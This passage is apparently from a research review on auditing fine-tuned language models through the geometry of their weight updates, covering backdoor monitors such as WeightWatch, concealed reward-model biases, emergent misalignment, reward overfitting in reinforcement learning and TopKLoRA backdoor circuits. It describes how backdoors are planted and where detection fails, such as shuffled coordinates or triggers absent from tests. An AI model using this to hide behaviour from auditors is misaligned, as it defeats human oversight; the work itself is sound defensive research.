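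This update had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench updates. The researchers kept one, two and then three directions per matrix. They again allowed GPT-5 ten guesses, so it could name at most ten of the biases.

| Directions kept | Biases correctly named | Responses that mentioned reward models | Investigator identified reward models as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | no |
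| 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |

The jump from no biases to three fits the idea that a behaviour with many parts needs more directions. A single direction per matrix may not be able to carry 52 separate context-dependent preferences, though it can influence many of them at once. But the evidence is only three correct guesses in a brief test of one model. The researchers did not test more than three directions, so it is unknown whether success would have kept rising or whether a larger share of the update would have restored the concealment. Still, one direction is not a safe default, because an auditor who stopped there would have found nothing in this test.

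### Concentration inherited from the inputs

An update can also be concentrated for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour it teaches. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one term per token, δaᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and δ describes how the output should change. The gradient's input directions are therefore combinations of the activations. If most activations point in a similar direction, the gradient will be concentrated along that direction too, whatever the training is for.

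Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured this effect. In a one-billion-parameter language model, 50 of the 2,048 directions entering the attention layers held 30–42% of the activations' energy. An even spread would give them 2.4%. The range covers ordinary text prediction, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses.

They then compared 14 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, the top 50 input directions held on average 2.08 times as much of the update's energy as expected by chance. To test whether the training objective mattered, they trained a smaller model, Pythia-410M, from a common starting point with three objectives. The ratio was 6.9 for continued text prediction, 3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 for DPO. The ratio for text prediction may be higher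 partly because they trained on text from the same source they used to find the top input directions.

Two further measurements showed that the effect came from the activations. Pairing each δ with the activation of a different token broke the link between inputs and corrections but barely changed the lean of the gradient, which was 7.9 instead of 7.6 for both fine-tuning methods. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, then reduced the figure to 3.1. The final shape of an update therefore depends on the inputs and the optimiser as well as on what the fine-tuning teaches.

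These ratios describe where an update points and do not measure its stable rank. In a model with 4,096 directions, a ratio of 2 means that the top 50 hold only about 2.4% of the update's energy, so we can't assume that skewed inputs explain stable ranks between 1 and 2. Skewed inputs do make it more likely that a behaviour and its concealment share input directions, which is when truncation mixes them. They can also make a leading direction reflect the model's inputs more than what it has learned, so an auditor should compare an update's concentration with that of harmless updates to the same matrix.

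### Monitoring twenty directions instead of one

If concentration were only a product of LoRA's limit on rank, methods that look for leading directions should fail on models trained without that limit. Zhong and Raghunathan tested such models with their method, WeightWatch. In each layer, it decomposes the updates to the attention and feed-forward output matrices and takes the top 20 output directions of each. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags a later input if the cosine for any direction falls outside the recorded range.

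After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n along a given direction, so it sets a new high or low with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it raises a false alarm is at most 2t/n.

The test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Some were trained with LoRA, some with full-parameter fine-tuning, and some with reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that raised an alarm by the end of the model's response. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 1%.

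| Trigger | LoRA | Full-parameter | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed string | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Several words together | 100% | 100% | – |
| Any one of several words | 66.7% | 93.3% | – |
| A longer phrase (two models) | 100% | – | – |

An enforced low rank is unnecessary, since the lowest rate came from a LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. But replacing the trigger words raised the rate only to 69.7%.

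In the full-parameter models, every miss came from checkpoints saved at steps 100 and 200 of training, before the backdoor matured at around step 250. The training data also affected detection. An earlier set of full-parameter models, trained on a smaller and less consistent dataset, produced incoherent text, and detection rates for the three kinds of trigger were 99%, 56% and 73%.

Full-parameter training may still have produced concentrated updates. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if gradient descent repeatedly fits one fixed input activation v, every update is a column vector times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one however long training lasts. A backdoor with a fixed trigger resembles this case. The results therefore show that concentration can arise without LoRA, but not whether the method would work on a behaviour spread over many directions.

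Models trained to forget a topic provide tentative evidence, since their change in behaviour is broader than a reaction to one string. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of responses about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to forget those subjects.

The most informative direction sometimes ranked below the first. In one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the twelfth direction of the update to an early-layer attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Cutting the update to rank one would have deleted that direction. A direction that ranks twelfth can still be strong enough to detect above the noise, so an auditor who ranks directions by strength has to examine more than the first few.

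Measuring only the size of the change in activations worked less well. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this by flagging inputs on which the fine-tuned model's activations were unusually far from the base model's. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this caught 97% of triggered prompts in one reinforcement-learning model but 12% in another. Safety training had also changed the activations, in some models more than the poisoning had. Measuring along separate directions distinguished these two changes, which the total distance combined.

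WeightWatch also depends on the base model. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without first subtracting the base weights, kept detection at 100% for two of the five reinforcement-learning models but dropped it below the false-alarm rate for another. An attacker could defeat the subtraction by shuffling the order of the model's internal coordinates, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the two sets of weights impossible to compare entry by entry. The shuffling would make the difference in weights suspiciously large, so the auditor would at least notice the tampering.

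Like sparse autoencoders, monitoring will miss a backdoor in an audit if the trigger never appears in the test conversations.

### Screening adapters without running them

Detection from weights alone avoids that problem. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose classifier separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one, also examined which statistics it relied on. The best single statistic was the top direction's share of the summed singular values for Qwen, spectral entropy for Gemma, and kurtosis for Llama. Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme entries dominate a matrix. Alone, it scored 0.98 on the scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.80 for the top direction's share. Like sparsity, kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates, so no purely spectral measure can capture the best evidence of a backdoor in the Llama adapters.

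Nominal rank had little effect on how well poisoned adapters separated from clean ones. The team combined four measures of this separation into a score from 0 to 1. For adapters on layer 21, the score was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Moving a rank-16 adapter to layer 9 lowered the score to 0.07. The layer was therefore a much better guide to the difficulty of detection than the rank.

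### Narrow training and readable traces

The way researchers build their test models may make these audits much easier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. This gives one direction per token position, taken from activations instead of weights.

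That direction often revealed the subject of the training. When the team translated it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant. Adding it to the model's activations made the model write text that resembled its training data. Training on number sequences alone had given one model a preference for cats, and its direction still translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty".

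The team gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5 and allowed it five exchanges with the models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The investigator with the results did about as well in a much less favourable test on ten of the models. In that test, the team subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so the difference included all of the training that had turned it into a chat assistant.

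Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its error by always representing that subject, even in unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the direction with the original model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them.

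Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace. One unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject. The added text also made the models learn the false facts somewhat less well, and in one case much less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their models may be easier to audit than models in which a bad behaviour emerges more diffusely.

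The two AuditBench training sets differ in this respect. Every document in the first describes PRISM-4 and its hidden behaviour, while half the transcripts in the second are ordinary conversations. Mixing in ordinary conversations could therefore have caused both the less concentrated updates and the lower success rates of transcript-trained models, without either one causing the other.

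## Reasoning training: one-direction adapters and full-rank updates

Backdoors and implanted quirks are narrow behaviours, which may be why their updates are concentrated. Learning to reason is a broader change, because the model learns to write long chains of steps, check them and start again before it answers. Ordinary reasoning training produces updates of nearly full rank, but an update with one direction per weight matrix can produce most of the improvement in reasoning.

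Ward and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They used supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, not reinforcement learning. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet it recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
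|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is rough because the tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the adapter solved three fewer than full fine-tuning did. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, it answered two fewer correctly.

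### Reading one number per matrix

A rank-one adapter adds baᵀ to a weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For an input activation x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the matrix's output. The direction b is fixed, so only the number a·x varies from token to token. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so 448 numbers describe the whole adapter's activity at a token. Higher-rank adapters have no such unique set of numbers.

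Some of these numbers are easy to interpret. One was high on the word "Wait", which reasoning models write before they reconsider a step, and another was high on the numerals that mark positions in the names of molecules. But when Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which each number was largest and asked a language model what they had in common, it judged only 22% of the adapter's directions to have one clean meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the original model.

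They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers together. Roughly 2,000 of its features were in use. The language model classified 62% of these as having one clean meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent.

A single direction can therefore still mix many meanings. The number a·x is a sum over all the features in x, each weighted by its overlap with a, so any feature that overlaps with a changes it. Rank one limits the adapter to writing one direction per matrix, but it doesn't limit how many kinds of input activate that direction. The autoencoder could separate the meanings because it took the whole pattern of numbers as input. If one number is high for both "Wait" and molecule names, and a second is high only for "Wait", the two together distinguish the cases.

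Even a clean label only describes when a number is high, not how it affects the model's answers. Ward and colleagues tried to show an effect by steering (adding a direction to the activations), but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much change, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack. Removing parts of the adapter was more informative. The model still did better than the original without the adapter's attention parts, but without the feed-forward parts it did worse than the original on one of the three tests and poorly on the others. So they could tell which parts of the adapter produced its effect, but could not confirm what any one direction contributed.

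Understanding the adapter also would not explain the fully trained model. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained rank-one adapters by reinforcement learning and compared them with the strongest direction of a full update. The cosine similarity was close to zero, though the output directions agreed somewhat better than the input directions.

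### One direction and emergent misalignment

A rank-one adapter can also make a model broadly harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a single rank-one adapter. It also reports that the adapter's direction turned abruptly during training as the misalignment set in. If this turn reliably accompanied misalignment, an auditor could watch for it without knowing which questions to ask the model.

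Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the turn is specific to misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three successive batches of financial advice, alternating between risky and sound. At each point they subtracted the adapter's current vector from its values five steps earlier and five steps later, then calculated the cosine between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed.

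The runs that began with risky advice had a spike at about step 200, but misaligned answers did not rise at the same time. In the later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, on both sound and risky advice, and the swings grew with each phase. A turn in the adapter's direction is therefore poor evidence of misalignment.

The control has two weaknesses. First, the spike comes from runs with a rank-one adapter, but Rao and colleagues compare it with misalignment rates from runs with rank-32 adapters. Second, the sound advice in those runs followed risky advice, so the model was recovering from misalignment rather than simply learning something harmless. However, they report similar oscillations in every configuration they tried.

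*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that as the adapter's nominal rank rose from 4 to 128, misaligned answers became more common, but the main direction in which training shifted the model hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the directions was 0.98 for ranks 4 and 16, and 0.94 for ranks 16 and 128.

The shift may also be harder to see when the rank of the update isn't limited. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the projection onto a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B declined as the LoRA rank increased and was lowest under full fine-tuning. An auditor who learned what to look for from rank-one test models might therefore underestimate how hard the shift is to find in a fully fine-tuned model.

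### Sparse changes with nearly full rank

Most reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

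A change to so few weights might seem bound to have low rank, but the updates to individual matrices had on average 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A small diagonal update shows how both can be true:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
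| Output 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Twenty of the 25 entries are zero, so 80% of the weights stay the same. But each row has its non-zero entry in a different column, so no row is a combination of the others and the rank is 5. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing 4,096 well-placed weights out of 16.8 million is enough for full rank. Reinforcement learning changed at least 4% of the weights, or about 164 per row if they are evenly spread, and almost any scattered change of that size would have full rank.

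A full-rank update can still have nearly all of its strength in one direction, as in the diagonal example, whose stable rank is only 1.04. Exact rank is even less useful to an auditor when computers store weights at limited precision. If the true update has rank one, adding it to the original weights and rounding every entry leaves tiny errors with no common pattern, and those errors alone will usually raise the rank to nearly full.

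Sparse updates also occur outside reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged in one case. But DPO left only about 7% unchanged when the training responses were unlike the model's own. How many weights change seems to depend mainly on how much the training text differs from what the model would already write.

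### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change to a weight of 0.02 that is smaller than about 0.00006.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing between bfloat16 values depends on their size. Below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the earlier count could miss real changes to small weights. Zhu's team counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement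 learning still left more weights unchanged, but its updates to several models look much less sparse than the earlier figures suggested.

Even the stricter count is based on the stored numbers, and training probably moved most of the "unchanged" weights by amounts too small for the format to record. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes every step larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a separate finding that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, with no improvement in performance.

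Rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, though, because supervised fine-tuning produces dense changes in the same format. Reinforcement learning must also have moved those weights less than supervised fine-tuning did. The changes are sparse in the stored model that an auditor receives, but this is weak evidence that the model learned to reason through a small, separate set of weights.

The same problem affects a result about retraining. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the original model, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model matched or outperformed the fully trained one, with average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 in one experiment and 72.2 against 69.8 in another. Over 90% of its weights were within 0.00001 of the fully trained model's, and all were within 0.0001. The scores show that the frozen weights did not need to change. The agreement between weights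 is less informative, because 0.0001 is less than one step of the number format for a weight of 0.02, and the original model might also have been within 0.0001 of the fully trained one.

### Learning away from the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that the visible changes follow a pattern set by the original model. Its principal directions are those with the largest singular values in its own weight matrices. Their account runs as follows:

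1. Each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to what they were. If the step changes the output probabilities by at most K, measured as KL divergence, and the curvature is at least μ, the update's Frobenius norm is at most about √(2K/μ).
2. Changes along the principal directions tend to disturb the outputs most, so a step with a limited budget goes mostly elsewhere.
3. Rounding hides the smallest movements, which makes the remaining pattern look sparse.

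The bound in the first step limits the size of an update but not its direction. Any small enough update would satisfy it and leave the principal directions almost unchanged. The claim that reinforcement learning avoids those directions therefore needs experimental evidence.

In the clearest measurement, on Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning left the singular values of the weight matrices almost identical and barely rotated their principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. An auditor who compared the spectra of the whole matrices before and after reinforcement learning would have found almost no difference. Decomposing the weight update instead avoids this problem.

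Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They approximated each original matrix by its strongest directions and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance, and small weights more often. But rounding alone would produce some of this, because a large weight must move further before its stored value changes. When they left out the principal weights that were also small, the rest changed even less often, as we would also expect from rounding.

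A second test is also weaker than it seems. Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged the internal coordinates of two layers without changing the model's behaviour, and then trained the model. The positions of the changed weights still matched those from an ordinary run in the other layers, but not in those two. They take this as proof that the model's geometry steers the updates. But rotating the coordinates mixes the entries of a matrix, and rearranging them moves the entries around, so the positions would stop matching even if training made exactly the same change to the computation.

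Restricting which weights could change gave better evidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned slowly when the team trained only the principal half of its weights. When they trained only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, training closely followed the unrestricted run. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often became unstable at high learning rates.

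These findings are consistent with the success of rank-one adapters, because an update can be concentrated in one direction that lies outside the model's principal directions. The principal directions are those of the original weights, whereas the update's leading directions are those of the difference between the weights before and after training.

### Most of the gain with little of the energy

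Although full updates have nearly full rank, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the improvement in reasoning is concentrated in the first singular direction of each update matrix. This direction changes almost linearly during training, so the researchers could predict later updates from early ones and train up to 2.5 times faster on average.

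The experiment behind this claim resembles the rank truncation used on AuditBench, but adds a rescaling step. Researchers keep only the first direction of each update, then scale it up so that its Frobenius norm equals that of the full update. Ye and colleagues explain that the first direction would otherwise be too small to have much effect, because most of the energy lies in the other directions.

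Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the MATH benchmark from 62.0% to 76.2%. When they kept only the first direction of each update and rescaled it, the model scored 75.8%, retaining 97% of the gain. Keeping two, four or eight directions made little difference, with scores between 75.4% and 76.0%. Yet the first direction held a median of only 18% of an update's energy.

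Restoring the full norm required multiplying a typical first direction by 1/√0.18, or 2.36. The result therefore shows that this direction is almost sufficient at more than twice its trained strength, but not that it was responsible for 97% of the improvement in the trained model, where it was weaker and worked alongside all the others.

Such updates look very different under different spectral measures. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, averaged over the matrices of four models. Squaring the inverse of this ratio gives an approximate stable rank.

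| Model size (parameters) | Largest singular value / Frobenius norm | Approximate stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.2% | 9 | 964 |
| 4 billion | 19.7% | 26 | 1,908 |
| 8 billion | 32.7% | 9 | 2,754 |
| 14 billion | 24.4% | 17 | 3,174 |

By stable rank, the updates to the 1.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter models are equally concentrated. By effective rank, the larger model's updates are almost three times as spread out, partly because its matrices have more directions. The high effective ranks suggest that the team calculated them from unsquared singular values. An auditor would not expect from either measure that one direction could almost reproduce the gain.

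### Updates with the same spectrum but different effects

Ji and colleagues then added a small part of the text-only model's reinforcement learning update to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related model that also accepts images. They tested the result on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. Every model in the table except the one in the first row also includes 5% of the difference between the original weights of the text-only model and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Adding only that 5% lowered the score slightly, to 74.7%.

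| Update added | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Full update | 76.7% |
| First direction at its original strength | 75.2% |
| First direction, rescaled | 81.0% |
| First 16 directions, rescaled | 78.3% |
| Random direction with the same energy (average of ten) | 74.1% |
| Last direction with the same energy | 73.1% |

When Ji and colleagues transplanted the updates, the rescaled first direction beat the full update by 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.5) and did better in 12 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. On the model that produced it, it scored slightly below the full update. The other directions were fitted to the text-only model, and some of their effects may interfere when transplanted.

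Rescaling was essential, because the first direction added almost nothing at its original strength. But extra strength alone was not enough, since multiplying the full update in each matrix by the same factors raised the score only to 77.6%.

The comparison with random and last directions is the most direct evidence that an update's spectrum does not determine its effect. In every matrix, the first, random and last directions were rank-one updates with the same energy, so every spectral measure is the same for all three. Yet the first direction raised the score by six points and the other two lowered it.

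Concentration also depends on the training method. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on eight models. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate tested. With supervised fine-tuning, it rose at moderate learning rates after about 25 steps.

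GRPO samples several answers to each problem and subtracts their average score from each answer's score, so below-average answers get negative scores. Liu and colleagues tested this step by training on one fixed set of answers with and without the subtraction. The spectrum became concentrated with the subtraction, as in GRPO, and behaved as in supervised training without it. Two reasoning models trained on the same subject matter may therefore differ in concentration because their developers scored the answers differently.

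### What the remaining directions do

The weaker directions can also improve reasoning. Cai and colleagues applied parts of a reinforcement-learning update to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 23.3% on a reasoning test. The strongest tenth of the directions, rescaled, raised the score to 40.3%. The weakest half raised it to about 30% without any rescaling, so the comparison favours the strong directions.

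Some of the changes outside an update's first direction may help only on the training problems. Ye and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in blocks of ten steps, and after each block replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled first direction. The model earned much lower rewards during training than in an ordinary run, but did almost as well on new problems. They conclude that ordinary training partly overfits to the reward. If so, an auditor looking for ways a model exploits its reward would have good reason to examine the discarded directions.

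The remaining directions also affect abilities that the training did not target. Ye and colleagues took five finished models, kept only the rescaled first direction of each update, and tested them on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. The table gives the scores before and after this change.

| Model | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
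| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

In the four Qwen-based models, safety scores fell by about four points and knowledge scores by about three. Each score has an uncertainty of one to two points, so the consistency of the drops is stronger evidence than any single drop. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's general abilities.

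The rescaling suggests that the amplified first direction probably does some damage itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for the first model in the table, scored 78.3 on safety with no reasoning update. If the other directions merely stored safe behaviour, removing the whole update should have been at least as harmful as removing part of it. In the full update, probably either the other directions offset the damage or the first direction is too weak to cause it. Testing the first direction at its original strength would help to separate these possibilities.

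The Llama model is the clearest example of the danger for an auditor. Its developer had combined reinforcement learning with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. Keeping only the first direction raised the model's safety score from 45 to 66, so whatever had made it less safe was mostly absent from that direction. An auditor who tested only the first direction would have overestimated the model's safety score by 21 points.

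## A backdoor in sparse and dense adapters of the same rank

Most comparisons between concentrated and spread-out updates also change the training data, the training method or the model. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, kept all of these fixed. They trained the same backdoor into pairs of adapters with the same nominal rank in the same layers. In the sparse adapter of each pair, only a few units could act on any given token. The backdoor occupied a much smaller share of the sparse adapters than of the dense ones. The number of layers an adapter covered also affected whether the backdoor could be removed without other damage.

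### Why an ordinary adapter has no fixed units

An adapter of nominal rank r seems to have r natural parts. Unit i is the i-th row of A, which determines the inputs the unit responds to, together with the i-th column of B, which is the direction it adds to the output. But other pairs of factors give the same update, and their units differ. For example, a rank-two update can be written as

b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ

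For any number t, it also equals

b₁(a₁ + ta₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − tb₁)a₂ᵀ

because the terms containing t cancel. The two versions always give the same output, but their first units respond to different inputs.

The effect of deleting a unit therefore also depends on how the update is factored. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, a₁ is perpendicular to a₂, and b₁ is perpendicular to b₂, so the update has a Frobenius norm of 1.41. Deleting the first unit of the first version changes the update by 1, while deleting the first unit of the second version with t = 100 changes it by about 100. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that, depending on the factors, deleting one unit can change an update by any amount from the update's smallest non-zero singular value upwards. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) notes that any method that ranks an adapter's units by importance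 must first break this symmetry.

### How TopKLoRA fixes the units

An ordinary adapter multiplies the input x by A and the result by B. TopKLoRA adds two steps in between:

1. It replaces every negative entry of Ax with zero, an operation called ReLU.
2. It keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

Each token then receives a sum of at most k of the directions in B. Different tokens use different units, so the adapter as a whole can still use all r directions.

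Mixing the units would now change which entries are negative and which are largest, and so change the output. The only changes that still preserve the output are reordering the units, and multiplying all of A by a positive number while dividing B by it. Neither changes what any unit responds to or the direction it adds.

A TopKLoRA adapter is sparse in its activity, but most entries of A and B are non-zero, unlike in weight-sparse models. The adapter applies different matrices of rank at most k to different tokens, so it has no single spectrum. Masiak and colleagues don't report singular values for the dense adapters either, so their experiment tests the effect of sparsity at a fixed nominal rank, not whether stable rank predicts how hard an audit is.

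According to interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, the page released with the adapters, standard software loads them without any warning as ordinary adapters with every unit active. An auditor who loaded them this way would be studying a different model, in which the backdoor may not work.

### The backdoor and the two tests

The team used Google's gemma-2-2b and two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data had 10,000 instructions, each marked with a harmless tag and paired with an ordinary answer. It also had copies of 500 of these instructions, each marked with a trigger tag and paired with a hostile phrase repeated ten times. The adapters covered one layer, nine consecutive layers or all layers, with five training runs for each arrangement. On held-out prompts, every model produced the phrase at least 94% of the time with the trigger and at most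 0.5% of the time without it.

To find the units responsible, the team compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the tag. They used gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed to the difference in the model's response. Starting with the weakest, they discarded each unit if the remaining ones still passed two tests on a small set of prompts. This gave a ranking, and they then tried larger and larger groups from the top of it on 1,000 triggered prompts, until one group passed both tests:

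- **Necessity:** with the group's units set to zero, the hostile phrase never appears.
- **Sufficiency:** with all the adapter's other units set to zero, the phrase appears as often as before, within two standard errors.

The base model stays intact throughout. The size of the resulting circuit is an upper limit, because the team tried only a fixed list of sizes and a different ranking might have produced a smaller one.

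### Circuit sizes

The table gives medians over five runs. The last two columns show how often the backdoor still worked after the team removed as many randomly chosen units as the circuit contains.

| Adapter | Circuit, dense | Circuit, sparse | Backdoor after random removal, dense | Backdoor after random removal, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
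| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

In the nine-layer gemma adapters, the median circuit had 2,800 of the 4,032 units in the dense version and 300 in the sparse one. The sparse circuit was smaller in all 30 matched pairs.

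The random control adds less evidence than it appears to. Removing 69% of an adapter at random would probably break most of what it had learned, while removing 7% might not. The control confirms that the dense circuits are hardly specific to particular units, but this is largely because they are so big.

Stopping the backdoor required removing far fewer units than a full circuit contains. Removing the top 1.2–6.8% of units was enough in the sparse adapters, compared with 20.6–38.9% in the dense ones.

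Limiting each token to a few units may not be the main reason for the difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team set k to 64 in rank-64 adapters. Every unit with a positive value then stayed active, and the adapters differed from ordinary ones only in having a ReLU. Two of the three nine-layer runs still had small circuits, containing 7.5% and 19.9% of the units, compared with a median of 5.0% at k = 8. The ReLU alone may therefore account for much of the reduction. The released adapters' training settings also include three small penalties that the paper does not mention, labelled decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. These could have contributed too if the dense adapters were trained without them.

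The choice of units also puts the dense adapters at a disadvantage. Masiak and colleagues searched among the rows and columns that training happened to produce, but a backdoor spread over many of these might occupy just a few singular directions. *W2T* (2026) proves that an update has the same singular directions whichever factors produce it, so they would have been a natural alternative, but the team did not try them. Setting units to zero may also disrupt dense adapters more, because most units in a sparse adapter are already zero at any given token.

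In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show that isolating a backdoor depends heavily on which units are searched and how. They used ordinary rank-16 adapters to put backdoors into two 8-billion-parameter models, then learned an on-off switch for each of the models' own neurons. Switching off 0.08–0.42% of the neurons reduced the backdoors' success rate from 86–100% to 0–15% and lowered scores on general tests by at most a few points.

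This test was easier because some backdoor responses could remain. The small percentages also represent many neurons. Their definition implies that every output of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers counts as a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B would then have about 1.4 million neurons, and 0.42% of them is almost 6,000, more than the 2,800 units in the median dense circuit for nine layers of gemma.

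### Removal without damage

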